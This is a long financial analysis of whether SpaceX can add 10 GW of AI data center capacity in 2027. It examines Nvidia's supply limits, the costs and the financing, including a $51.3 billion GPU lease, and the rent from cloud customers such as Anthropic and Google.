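Nvidia forecasts its revenue, but not how many GPUs it will make. In November it raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 to about 75%. That fiscal year runs from the start of February 2027 to the end of January 2028, so it nearly matches the calendar year of SpaceX's plan.

Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue is the starting point for converting the forecast into dollars. Revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter and $96.2 billion in the second, according to the company's second-quarter results. Nvidia reported $115.8 billion for the third quarter, 93% of it from data centers. It expects about $130 billion in the fourth, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a Chinese translation of the November earnings call.

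The price of Nvidia's equipment per gigawatt is less certain. SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt covers buildings and power as well as computers. If 60–80% of that goes to Nvidia, Nvidia receives $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2027 | About $424 billion |
| Revenue in fiscal 2028, at 75% growth | About $741 billion |
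| Data center revenue in fiscal 2028, at 93% of the total | About $689 billion |
| Nvidia equipment for 10 GW | $300–400 billion |
| SpaceX's share of data center revenue | 44–58% |

By this estimate, Nvidia's output for the year would be 17 to 23 GW. Musk also saw a small chance that SpaceX would have over 20 GW in 2027. Even if he meant total capacity at the end of the year, SpaceX would have to add at least 17 GW, which would take three-quarters or more of Nvidia's data center sales.

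10 GW could require a larger share of Nvidia's data center sales than the table shows, because SpaceX can count only the GPUs it has installed by December 31. Many of the GPUs Nvidia ships in the last quarter of fiscal 2028 will arrive too late. If SpaceX needs three months to receive and install each shipment, the relevant sales would be those from November 2026 to October 2027. Assuming steady growth, Nvidia's data center sales in that period would be about $600 billion, and SpaceX would need 50–67% of them.

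A lower price of $25 billion per gigawatt would reduce SpaceX's share of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 data center sales to 36%. But prices are more likely to rise, since Shilov reports that higher costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for that year. Some of the 75% growth would then come from higher prices rather than from more GPUs.

SpaceX has never needed this large a share of Nvidia's chips. It expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on all its capital projects in the last quarter of 2026. Even if it spent all of that on GPUs and paid for all its new GPUs in that quarter, the total would be about 30% of Nvidia's likely data center sales in roughly the same period.

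Nvidia's other customers would have to accept almost no growth. If SpaceX bought $300 billion to $400 billion of equipment, $289 billion to $389 billion would be left for the others. All of Nvidia's data center customers, including SpaceX, are on course to spend about $394 billion in fiscal 2027. Yet Nvidia said in August that demand for its AI chips was growing by 100% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

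### Memory and packaging

Nvidia designs its GPUs, but other companies make them and supply the memory. Each GPU sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which provide data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Only a few companies make this memory, and their factories also make memory for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last until the end of fiscal 2028, according to CIO Dive. That period covers all of SpaceX's 2027 plan. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that overall supply would "remain a bottleneck" for at least that long, CFO Dive reports.

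Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth could hold even if memory output grows by only about 20% a year, as Musk estimates, because AI can use memory that would otherwise go to other products. As an invented example, suppose factories make 100 units of memory and AI uses 30. If output rises to 120 and AI's use rises by 75% to 52.5, everyone else gets 67.5 units instead of 70. Makers of phones and computers would get slightly less memory and pay more for it.

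This could work for one year, but not for many. Competition for parts is already raising Nvidia's costs. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.9% in the third quarter, and Liu reports that Nvidia expects it to fall to 71–72% in the fourth.

Vera Rubin should make the memory shortage somewhat less of a problem for SpaceX's target. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the same as a GB300 GPU, but draws more power. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin therefore needs about 30–40% less of this memory than a gigawatt of GB300. However, Rubin uses a newer kind of high-bandwidth memory, which could be harder to make in large quantities. SpaceX's 3.1 to 3.8 million GPUs would need about a billion gigabytes of it.

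A packaging plant mounts the GPU chips and memory together on a base with extremely fine wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, also does much of this work. A shortage of packaging can delay finished GPUs even when there is enough of every other part. On the November call, Nvidia said it had brought in more suppliers of packaging and of the substrates underneath, which suggests it needed more capacity than its existing suppliers could offer.

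Nvidia has good reason to be confident in its forecast. Its purchase commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, according to Shilov. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72–73% in fiscal 2028, so making $741 billion of products would cost about $204 billion. The commitments would cover nearly two years of production at that rate. Some of them are probably for later years, since Kress said Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

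The forecast could also rise again. In August, Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* said that the forecast was limited by supply and could prove conservative if suppliers expanded faster. At that time, growth of 70% implied close to $700 billion of revenue. Three months later, with more supply available, the forecast implied about $741 billion. The increase would cover about one gigawatt of equipment. Even if SpaceX got all of that extra supply, it would still need another 9 GW.

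### SpaceX's understanding with Nvidia

On the August call, Musk said SpaceX had decided to build only with Nvidia's systems because he considered Vera Rubin the best design. He also said SpaceX had an "understanding" with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027.

An understanding could be anything from a conversation to a signed supply contract, and Musk gave no percentage. A fifth of Nvidia's output would be a very significant share, but it would provide only about 3.4 to 4.6 GW. Musk was also speaking 11 weeks before he raised the target. In August SpaceX needed about 8 GW for 2027, so it would have to have secured about a quarter more GPUs since then to reach 10 GW.

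Nvidia hasn't publicly confirmed the share that Musk described. On the November call, Kress named SpaceX as one of the companies that had adopted the Vera processor. Amazon, Oracle, Meta, OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave have also adopted it, so SpaceX's adoption is evidence that it works with Nvidia, but not that it will get priority for GPUs.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, resigned on November 12 after the disclosure of personal conduct that broke company rules. He was the person most likely to have reached the understanding with Musk. Kress, now interim chief executive, said that Nvidia's customers and suppliers were "100% behind us", Kerravala reports. Unlike a contract, an informal promise might not survive Huang's departure, especially if the next chief executive had to disappoint larger and longer-standing customers to keep it.

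Nvidia's method of allocating GPUs could favor SpaceX. According to 刘, Nvidia charges customers the same prices and gives priority to those whose data centers and funding are ready. SpaceX's fast construction and its plan to build more power and cooling than it needs would help it get priority. But if SpaceX fell behind, for example because it had too few turbines or chillers in mid-2027, Nvidia could send the GPUs to customers who could switch them on. SpaceX couldn't easily solve this by offering to pay more, although Nvidia might help it finance land, power and buildings.

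Buying from one supplier lets SpaceX repeat the same building design and train its crews on one kind of rack. The company also plans to use the simplified Nvidia system from its Starmind satellites in data centers on the ground. Musk said it would cost less and work better than a standard rack. It could also speed up installation later, but SpaceX would have to test the new design during its busiest year of construction yet.

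SpaceX has no other source of chips if Nvidia falls short. The Decoder notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that OpenAI has announced 6 GW of capacity using chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. Musk could still decide to use other chips, but that would require changes to software and buildings designed for Nvidia's racks, and other customers have already claimed much of AMD's output.

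### Other buyers in the queue

Hyperscalers spent $60 billion on Nvidia's data center equipment in the third quarter, 56% of the total, according to 刘. If they keep that share, about $303 billion of equipment will be left for other customers in fiscal 2028. Unless Nvidia counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler, SpaceX's 10 GW would leave none of that for smaller cloud companies, governments or ordinary businesses.

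Nvidia also has large orders from other customers. Amazon has agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs, CIO Dive reported in August, and the investment site INDmoney says Amazon will spread them over 2027 and 2028. At 1.9 to 3.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 4 to 6 GW. SpaceX would need at least one and a half times as many GPUs in one year. Amazon also makes its own Trainium chips, so this order covers only part of its growth.

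OpenAI has announced at least 10 GW of Nvidia capacity, according to The Decoder, though installing it will probably take several years. Meta plans to use more Vera Rubins for its AI agents. Microsoft will want GPUs for much of the 10 GW or more of data center capacity it has contracted for in 2026.

Some of these companies may not mind if GPUs go to SpaceX. Anthropic and Google already rent SpaceX's computers, and SemiAnalysis expects Microsoft to become its largest customer. A company that can't get its own data center ready in time could rent GPUs in SpaceX's buildings, and Nvidia would make the same sale either way. But a hyperscaler whose own buildings are ready would have little reason to let SpaceX buy the GPUs and rent them to it at a profit.

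## What the buildout costs and how it could be financed

Adding 10 GW in 2027 would cost $500 billion at SemiAnalysis's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX is on course to spend $83 billion to $88 billion on all its capital projects in 2026. Its cash, its earnings and the borrowing it had arranged by early December would cover about a third of the $500 billion.

### Chips, buildings and power

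Most of the money goes to chips. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that equipment for Nscale, a company that rents out GPUs, costs $28.1 million per megawatt of IT power. It estimated the full cost of one Nscale site, Monarch, at about $37 million per megawatt, so equipment makes up roughly 76% of the total. The table applies that share to SemiAnalysis's $50 billion and, as before, uses a price of $1 million to $1.5 million per megawatt for gas turbines.

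| Part | Cost per GW | Cost of 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and other computer equipment | About $38 billion | About $380 billion |
| Gas turbines | $1.2–1.8 billion | $12–18 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | $10–11 billion | $100–110 billion |

SpaceX's cost breakdown may differ, but it probably can't save much on chips, since Nvidia says it charges customers the same prices. Halving the cost of everything else would save only 12% of the total.

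### What SpaceX's accounts imply

In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure and added 0.4 GW, or $39.5 billion per gigawatt. Cape Fear's figures imply that it spent about $16.4 billion in the third quarter and added 0.3 GW, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. However, SpaceX's costs are unlikely to have risen by nearly 40% in three months.

The difference comes largely from timing. SpaceX pays for land, turbines and walls months before it can install a GPU and count the capacity. In the second quarter, for example, it was paying for MiniHard, whose roof was still half finished in mid-June. Rounding also contributes. An increase of 0.4 GW could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5 GW, so the second-quarter cost could be between $32 billion and $53 billion per gigawatt. Combining the two quarters gives a steadier estimate of $46 billion, with a range of $40 billion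 to $54 billion.

Leased chips add capacity without adding to capital expenditure, so they make the cost per gigawatt look lower than it is. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX received $3.9 billion of equipment through leases and other financing in the first half of the year. If all of it arrived in the second quarter, counting it would raise that quarter's cost to about $49 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly high.

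### Cape Fear's lower estimate

Cape Fear Advisors calculate that SpaceX would have to spend at least $225 billion on computing in 2027 to reach 13 GW. They start from the company's forecasts for the fourth quarter of 2026, taking the lowest spending and the largest increase in capacity. They also assume that AI keeps its third-quarter share of spending, about 84%:

$35 billion × 84% ÷ 1.3 GW = about $22.5 billion per GW

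At $22.5 billion per gigawatt, 10 GW would cost $225 billion. Dividing all of SpaceX's AI capital expenditure through September, $58.8 billion, by its 1.7 GW of capacity gives an upper estimate of about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, or $362 billion for 10.5 GW.

The real cost is almost certainly above the lower figure, which is less than Nscale pays for equipment alone. SpaceX could spend so little in the fourth quarter only if it leased many of the new GPUs or paid for them at another time.

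The upper figure may also be too low because it leaves out leased chips, although it is inflated by spending on unfinished data centers. SpaceX's prospectus listed more than $20 billion of AI equipment lease obligations to related parties, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. Adding $20 billion would raise the upper figure to about $46 billion per gigawatt, although some of those obligations are probably interest or payments for equipment that hadn't arrived.

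### How much SpaceX spends now

| Period | Total capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $10.1 billion |
| Second quarter | $18.4 billion |
| Third quarter | $19.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter, forecast | $35–40 billion |
| Average quarter in 2027, if 10 GW costs $500 billion | $125 billion |

The first-quarter figure comes from *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026). Even at the fourth-quarter pace, SpaceX would spend only $140 billion to $160 billion in a year, less than a third of $500 billion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 3 GW, and only if SpaceX spent nothing on rockets or satellites. That annual spending is also well below Cape Fear's $225 billion.

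SpaceX could install 10 GW without reporting $500 billion of capital expenditure in 2027, because it will pay some of the bills in 2026 and others in 2028, and may never report leased chips as capital expenditure. But someone still has to provide the money before Nvidia delivers the chips.

### Cash and earnings

SpaceX had $100 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June. Most of that came from its share sale, which raised $85.7 billion after costs. SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds, with an average interest rate of 5.855% and an average life of 11.7 years. It used part of the proceeds to repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it arranges longer-term funding. The bonds may therefore have provided as little as $5 billion of new money.

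SpaceX is now spending much more than it earns. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the declining value of its equipment, was $8.8 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界. That was less than half its capital expenditure. If the fourth-quarter figure is between $9 billion and $18 billion, SpaceX will end 2026 with roughly $60 billion to $70 billion of cash and securities.

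| Source of money for 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and securities at the end of 2026 (estimate) | $60–70 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $35–60 billion |
| Lease financing for GPUs | $44 billion |
| Total | About $140–175 billion |

The lower EBITDA figure is four times the third quarter's. The higher one assumes that SpaceX reaches its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue in December and stays there, at its third-quarter profit margin. Neither includes earnings from data centers that open in 2027, and both overstate the money available because SpaceX must also pay interest and taxes. The total would cover 28–35% of $500 billion and fall at least $50 billion short of even Cape Fear's lower estimate.

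### The $51.3 billion GPU lease

SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter on October 24 for a GPU lease of about $40 billion and expected to complete the lease before the end of the year, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. *SpaceX secures $40B in financing for GPUs* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that Musk said the next day that SpaceX had closed $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs, although the lease was not yet complete.

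The deal then grew. On November 20, the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs said they had priced about $44 billion of notes to fund it, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). On December 1, SpaceX signed a lease for up to $51.3 billion of equipment. The $40 billion, $44 billion and $51.3 billion figures all describe the same deal, although EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) called the lease "another large funding channel".

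An entity managed by an Apollo affiliate will buy the GPUs in batches and lease them to SpaceX. Second Order by TKN (2026), in *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*, sets out the terms. SpaceX pays 15% before the entity buys each batch, or about $7.7 billion in all. It repays the remaining $43.6 billion in 19 quarterly installments, with interest of about 8.28% a year, and can then buy the equipment for a nominal sum. Once all the chips have arrived, the first full year would cost:

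$9.2 billion of repayments + $3.3 billion of interest = $12.5 billion

Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* that analysts have reached the same total. SpaceX must pay that amount even if the price of computing falls.

The interest rate is about 2.4 percentage points higher than the rate on SpaceX's bonds, even though the lenders can claim the chips if SpaceX stops paying. One reason may be doubt about what the chips would then be worth. Faisal reports that the rating agency KBRA considers their value in a forced sale uncertain. The 15% payment, which wasn't part of the October terms, gives lenders some protection against a fall in that value.

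*Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Musk described the debt as mostly "callable", meaning SpaceX could repay it early. Under the signed lease, however, SpaceX would have to repay the outstanding balance plus a "make-whole" amount, which compensates lenders for lost interest. Early repayment would therefore save SpaceX little if the chips stopped earning enough.

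At an equipment cost of $28 billion to $38 billion per gigawatt, the lease pays for the chips in 1.3 to 1.8 GW of data centers. Many of these chips may be for the training cluster that Musk wants by the end of June, which would draw 1.2 to 1.4 GW. The chips are due in the first half of 2027, and Miller (2026) writes in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* that they will power Grok. SpaceX would need roughly five or six more deals of this size to lease the chips for the rest of the 10 GW.

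Investors wanted more of the notes than Apollo and Goldman first offered, which suggests that SpaceX could arrange another lease. Arranging several more in one year would be much harder. SpaceX called this one the largest GPU financing ever, and the previous record was a $36 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, Miller reports. Musk has said that debt markets are closed to most AI companies, and he expects many of the smaller cloud companies to fail or merge. That could leave more money for SpaceX, but widespread failures would also put used GPUs on the market, which would lower the value of the chips behind SpaceX's own leases.

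### Would Nvidia lend the money?

SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to give SpaceX credit. This would be vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer the money to buy its products or lets the customer pay later. SpaceX had also considered Google's and AMD's chips, so SemiAnalysis thought Nvidia's financial help had probably decided the choice. Neither SpaceX nor Nvidia had publicly confirmed such credit by early December.

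The Apollo lease is modest evidence against the idea of Nvidia supporting SpaceX's purchases. According to Second Order by TKN, the lease's main backers are BlackRock, KKR and an arm of Goldman Sachs, and SpaceX's filing doesn't name Nvidia. Nvidia could still support later purchases, or may have given help that SpaceX hasn't disclosed.

Nvidia could let SpaceX delay most of the payments for its equipment and still cover its own direct costs. At the 72–73% gross margin Nvidia expects, $380 billion of equipment would cost about $105 billion to produce. But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the same equipment to companies that pay promptly. And if it lent to SpaceX and demand for AI computing then fell, it would lose sales just as a large borrower ran into trouble.

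### More debt or more shares

If SpaceX could lease all $380 billion of chips on the Apollo terms, it would have to pay $57 billion in advance, plus about $120 billion for buildings, power and cooling. That comes to about $177 billion before any rent on the chips, compared with $95 billion to $130 billion of cash and earnings. Lenders would have to provide the remaining $323 billion for the chips, more than seven times as much as in the Apollo deal.

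SpaceX's debt had already risen from $14 billion to about $23 billion during 2025, including a $4.5 billion lease of AI equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, according to Pau and Weinberg's *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year*. The new bonds, the Apollo lease and the related-party leases now total roughly $90 billion, or about two and a half times SpaceX's annualized third-quarter EBITDA. Leasing the remaining chips would raise that ratio to between six and ten, depending on how much EBITDA grows.

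SpaceX could lose its investment-grade status, which rating agencies give to borrowers they consider relatively safe, if it borrows on this scale. Companies with that status usually owe no more than three or four times their EBITDA. Johnsen told investors in August that SpaceX would preserve "a strong investment-grade balance sheet". SpaceX would need its earnings to rise very quickly to keep that promise while borrowing this much.

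SpaceX could also sell more shares. Before its August results it was worth about $1.5 trillion, going by Gerut's figures, so new shares worth a tenth of the company would have raised about $150 billion. A sale that large would probably push the price down, and investors had already reacted badly to the spending. AI capital expenditure in the second quarter was 47.5% above analysts' forecasts, and the shares fell 14% after the results (Patra and Kapadia, 2026, *SpaceX postQ*). Analysts have since raised their forecasts, and third-quarter spending was almost exactly what they expected. But a plan to spend six times as much in 2027 as in 2026 may still cause concern.

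### Money that comes back within a year

SpaceX argues that it can finance the buildout because its data centers pay for themselves quickly. Johnsen said in August that new computing capacity was earning back its cost in less than a year. That payback depends on customers continuing to pay very high rents. He compared the spending to the cost of goods sold, the money a manufacturer spends on materials and soon recovers from customers. On that view, SpaceX needs enough money to start each group of buildings, and the rents help pay for the next.

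A fast payback would reduce the amount SpaceX has to raise but not eliminate it. Suppose SpaceX opened 10 GW at an even pace through 2027, rented out all of it, and recovered the cost of each gigawatt 12 months after it opened. By the end of December, the average gigawatt would have been open for half the year, so SpaceX would have recovered $250 billion of the $500 billion cost. It would have to find the other $250 billion elsewhere, and more if it used some of the capacity for Grok.

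SpaceX would also need the most outside money early in the year. It has to pay for land, turbines and chip deposits before a building opens, and few of the new buildings would be earning rent by the spring. If they opened late, SpaceX would collect rent later but still have to pay most of the bills on schedule, so it might have to slow down the next buildings as well.

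## Who would rent the capacity, and at what price

From December 2026, SpaceX's three named cloud customers (Anthropic, Google and the startup Reflection AI) are due to pay it a total of about $50 billion a year. All three can leave on 90 days' notice after a short initial period. Every known contract starts in 2026, so SpaceX has not yet announced a customer for the 10 GW it plans to add in 2027.

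### The contracts signed so far

Anthropic is the largest customer. In May it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies have since enlarged the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October share registration, which gives a total of up to $120.5 billion and a monthly rate of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity.

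Google's contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 at $920 million a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Either side can give notice after December 31, 2026, according to the SpaceX filing quoted in Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for GB300s in Memphis, Asianet Newsable reports.

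SpaceX has disclosed two other contracts without naming the customers. SpaceX's transcript of the August call shows that Johnsen announced one with $6.7 billion of revenue over six months. In September he told a Goldman Sachs conference about the other, worth $13.3 billion a year, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

| Customer | Monthly payment | Period | Maximum total | Earliest exit |
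|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion from December | May 2026 into 2029 | $120.5 billion | April and May 2027, for two agreements |
| Google | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | About $30 billion | End of March 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | July 2026 through 2029 | $6.3 billion | End of December 2026 |
| Unnamed, announced in August | $1.1 billion on average | Six months from October 2026 | $6.7 billion | Not disclosed |
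| Unnamed, announced in September | $1.11 billion | From December 1, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The unnamed contracts in the last two rows may overlap with Anthropic's in the first. Anthropic's monthly rent has risen by about $1.85 billion since May, enough to include either unnamed contract but not quite both. The $6.7 billion deal is a likely candidate for the overlap because its six months, starting in October, end in March 2027, when one of Anthropic's non-cancelable periods also ends. At least one unnamed contract must be additional to the $50 billion a year from the named customers, so the known contracts are worth about $63 billion to $77 billion a year.

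### What a 90-day exit does to the income

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales. The original Anthropic and Google deals alone had a maximum value of about $75 billion, and cancellation rights probably explain the gap. If Anthropic, Google and Reflection had all cancelled as early as the original terms allowed, they would have paid roughly $13 billion.

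The larger Anthropic deal could also end early. In Cape Fear's timeline, one agreement ends in early April 2027 at the earliest and the other at the end of May. Anthropic would owe between $12 billion and $19 billion from December until then, depending on how the rent is split between the two agreements. It would owe the other $100 billion or so only if it chose to stay.

SpaceX can also end the contract early. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". If rents rise, SpaceX can give notice and charge the next customer more, but if they fall, the customer can give notice and rent elsewhere or demand a lower price. The rent can therefore move to the market level within months, whereas a conventional multi-year contract would protect SpaceX from a fall.

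SpaceX also cited the clause in June, when it explained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) why it hadn't filed the Anthropic agreements in full. Companies must file contracts on which their business substantially depends, and SpaceX argued that its business couldn't depend that much on contracts with a 90-day exit. It added that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else. One customer's share of SpaceX's revenue has since risen from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX calls this customer "Customer B", but Bloomberg has identified it as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

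Anthropic is unlikely to leave as soon as it can. Before the deal grew, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. Replacement capacity will also be slow to arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic has $213.8 billion of computing commitments that are conditional or carry termination rights, but only $4.3 billion of that is expected to fall due by the end of September 2027.

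But Anthropic has a reason to leave SpaceX eventually, because its short-term computing costs more than its long-term capacity. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX. Google has called its own deal short-term "bridge capacity" to meet surging demand, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. Both companies may want SpaceX's computers mainly until their own arrive.

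### How SemiAnalysis arrives at $30 billion to $50 billion

SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX can charge far more than the usual rent because AI companies earn so much from each gigawatt. Its calculation has four steps:

1. It starts with a rent of $3 per GPU-hour, or about $26,000 per GPU per year. It puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $12 billion a year, which implies some 460,000 GPUs.
2. It simulates a leading AI model running on GB300s and doing the kind of work that coding agents do. This gives the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, that a gigawatt could process.
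3. It multiplies those tokens by the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic charge businesses for using their models. The result is over $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt per year.
4. At the usual rent, the AI company would keep about $88 billion of that. SpaceX could therefore charge $30 billion to $50 billion and still leave its customer with at least $50 billion.

SemiAnalysis calls this "value-based pricing". A landlord that charged its costs plus a margin would ask much less. SemiAnalysis argues that SpaceX can charge more because it can deliver a large cluster in three to five months and hardly anyone else can.

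The first Anthropic deal supports the lower end of the range. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. Colossus 1, with about 300 MW of power, provided over 220,000 of them. If the rest drew 2 kilowatts each, total power was about half a gigawatt, and the rent was about $30 billion per gigawatt per year.

No public contract confirms the upper end. Musk gave the same range on the August call, guessing that SpaceX could earn $30 to $50 per watt from Rubin chips, or $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. He didn't say over what period, and he asked analysts to "take a guess as a guess". If he meant $50 billion a year, a GB300 would rent for about $12.50 an hour, more than four times the rent in SemiAnalysis's first step.

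The $100 billion estimate comes from a simulation of what one gigawatt could earn in a year at current prices, and it becomes less reliable as capacity grows. If customers rented 5 GW and used all of it to sell model output, they would have to sell $500 billion a year to match the estimate. They would probably have to cut prices to find that many buyers. They would also use some of the capacity to train new models, which brings in no revenue directly.

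### Does a gigawatt pay for itself in a year?

The payback period is the one-time cost of building a gigawatt, for which SemiAnalysis allows $50 billion, divided by the yearly rent of up to $50 billion. The table also uses a cost of $46 billion, which is implied by SpaceX's accounts for the second and third quarters, and leaves out running costs.

| Yearly rent per GW | Basis | Payback at $50 billion per GW | Payback at $46 billion per GW |
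|---|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $3 per GPU-hour | 4.2 years | 3.8 years |
| $14 billion | What Microsoft charges OpenAI, by SemiAnalysis's estimate | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| $30 billion | Low end of SpaceX's range | 20 months | 18 months |
| $50 billion | High end of SpaceX's range | 12 months | 11 months |

SemiAnalysis wrote that $30 billion to $50 billion a year would pay back the construction cost "in less than a year". But using its own figure for that cost, payback would take a full year at the top of the range and more than a year and a half at the bottom, which is closer to what Anthropic first agreed to pay.

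Johnsen's claim of a payback in under a year could still be true of SpaceX's own cash. If SpaceX leased $38 billion of chips on the terms of the Apollo deal, it would need about $18 billion of its own cash per gigawatt, for the advance payment on the chips and for the building, power and cooling. A rent of $30 billion a year would leave about $21 billion after the lease payments, so SpaceX would recover its cash in about ten months. At a rent of $12 billion a year, it would take about five years, and the chips would be old by then.

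In either case, SpaceX needs its customers to stay well beyond the period they have committed to. If a customer rented a new gigawatt at $30 billion a year and left after six months, SpaceX would have recovered $15 billion of a $50 billion cost.

### Microsoft and the missing 3 GW contract

SemiAnalysis forecasts that Microsoft will be the largest customer, and assumes it will rent 3 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt. This is conjecture, and the free part of the article gives only reasons why such a deal would make sense.

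Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models without paying to train them, and in April 2026 it stopped having to share a fifth of the revenue, according to SemiAnalysis. But it has promised OpenAI about 7 GW of computing capacity, by the firm's estimate, which leaves too little for selling those models itself. Most of the capacity Microsoft contracted for in 2026 will arrive only in late 2027 and 2028. SpaceX could supply capacity in the meantime, and a 90-day exit would let Microsoft stop paying when its own data centers opened.

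The price is harder to believe. Three gigawatts at $50 billion each would cost Microsoft $150 billion a year. SemiAnalysis values all the commitments Microsoft had made in 2026, for more than 10 GW, at about $300 billion over their full length. Microsoft would pay half that in a single year for less than a third of the capacity. It would also have to sell $300 billion of model output to earn the $100 billion per gigawatt that justifies that price. A smaller deal at $30 billion per gigawatt would better fit both the known price and Microsoft's temporary shortage.

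Even a 3 GW contract would leave 7 GW of the 2027 addition for Grok and other customers. If Microsoft rented mainly to cover a temporary shortfall, it might leave in 2028, just as SpaceX finished the last of the new buildings.

### How much Grok would use

SemiAnalysis assumes that only half of the capacity added in 2027 will earn money and that the Grok and Cursor teams will use the rest for training. Musk estimates about 10% for training Grok, which would be 1.3 GW out of 13 GW. SemiAnalysis sets aside 5 GW for training out of the new 10 GW alone.

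SpaceX may not rent out all of the other 90% in Musk's estimate, because Grok also needs computers to answer its users. In October, Musk said that Grok Bot, an AI agent that SpaceX sells to businesses as a kind of virtual employee, might eventually use most of the company's computing, 金融界 reported. SpaceX would then depend less on tenants and more on whether Grok Bot's customers paid enough to match the lost rent. Musk said Grok Bot's use was growing faster than that of any product he had seen, but SpaceX hasn't published Grok Bot's revenue separately.

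SemiAnalysis is cautious about Grok, since it counts no revenue from running the model for users, but less cautious about rent. Renting out half of the 10 GW would bring in $250 billion a year at the top of the price range, $150 billion at the bottom, and $60 billion at $3 per GPU-hour.

### From $58 billion to $1 trillion

SpaceX's revenue targets use annualized revenue run rate (ARR), one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. They cover the whole company, including Starlink and rockets.

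| Measure | Whole company | AI division |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $14.6 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue times four | $58 billion | $30 billion |
| SpaceX's ARR target for December 2026 | $100 billion | Not given |
| SemiAnalysis's ARR forecast for the end of 2027 | $300 billion | Not given |
| Musk's ARR forecast for the end of 2027 | $500 billion to $1 trillion | Not given |

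The December target looks achievable. If the rest of SpaceX's business brings in as much per month as it did in the third quarter, December payments from Anthropic, Google and Reflection would bring ARR to about $86 billion. At least one of the unnamed contracts should raise that to about $100 billion. Growth at Starlink, where revenue rose 22% in the third quarter, could add more. SpaceX would miss the target if it couldn't switch on the computers in time to charge full rent for all of December.

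Musk's forecast for 2027 requires almost everything to go right. Suppose SpaceX reached 13 GW, used 10% to train Grok and rented out the rest, with other revenue unchanged. It would need an average rent of about $40 billion per gigawatt to reach $500 billion in revenue, and over $80 billion per gigawatt to reach $1 trillion. The higher rent is far above the most that Musk or SemiAnalysis has suggested. SpaceX could earn that much only by selling the output of AI models itself, at close to the revenue that SemiAnalysis estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

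### Whether rents will hold

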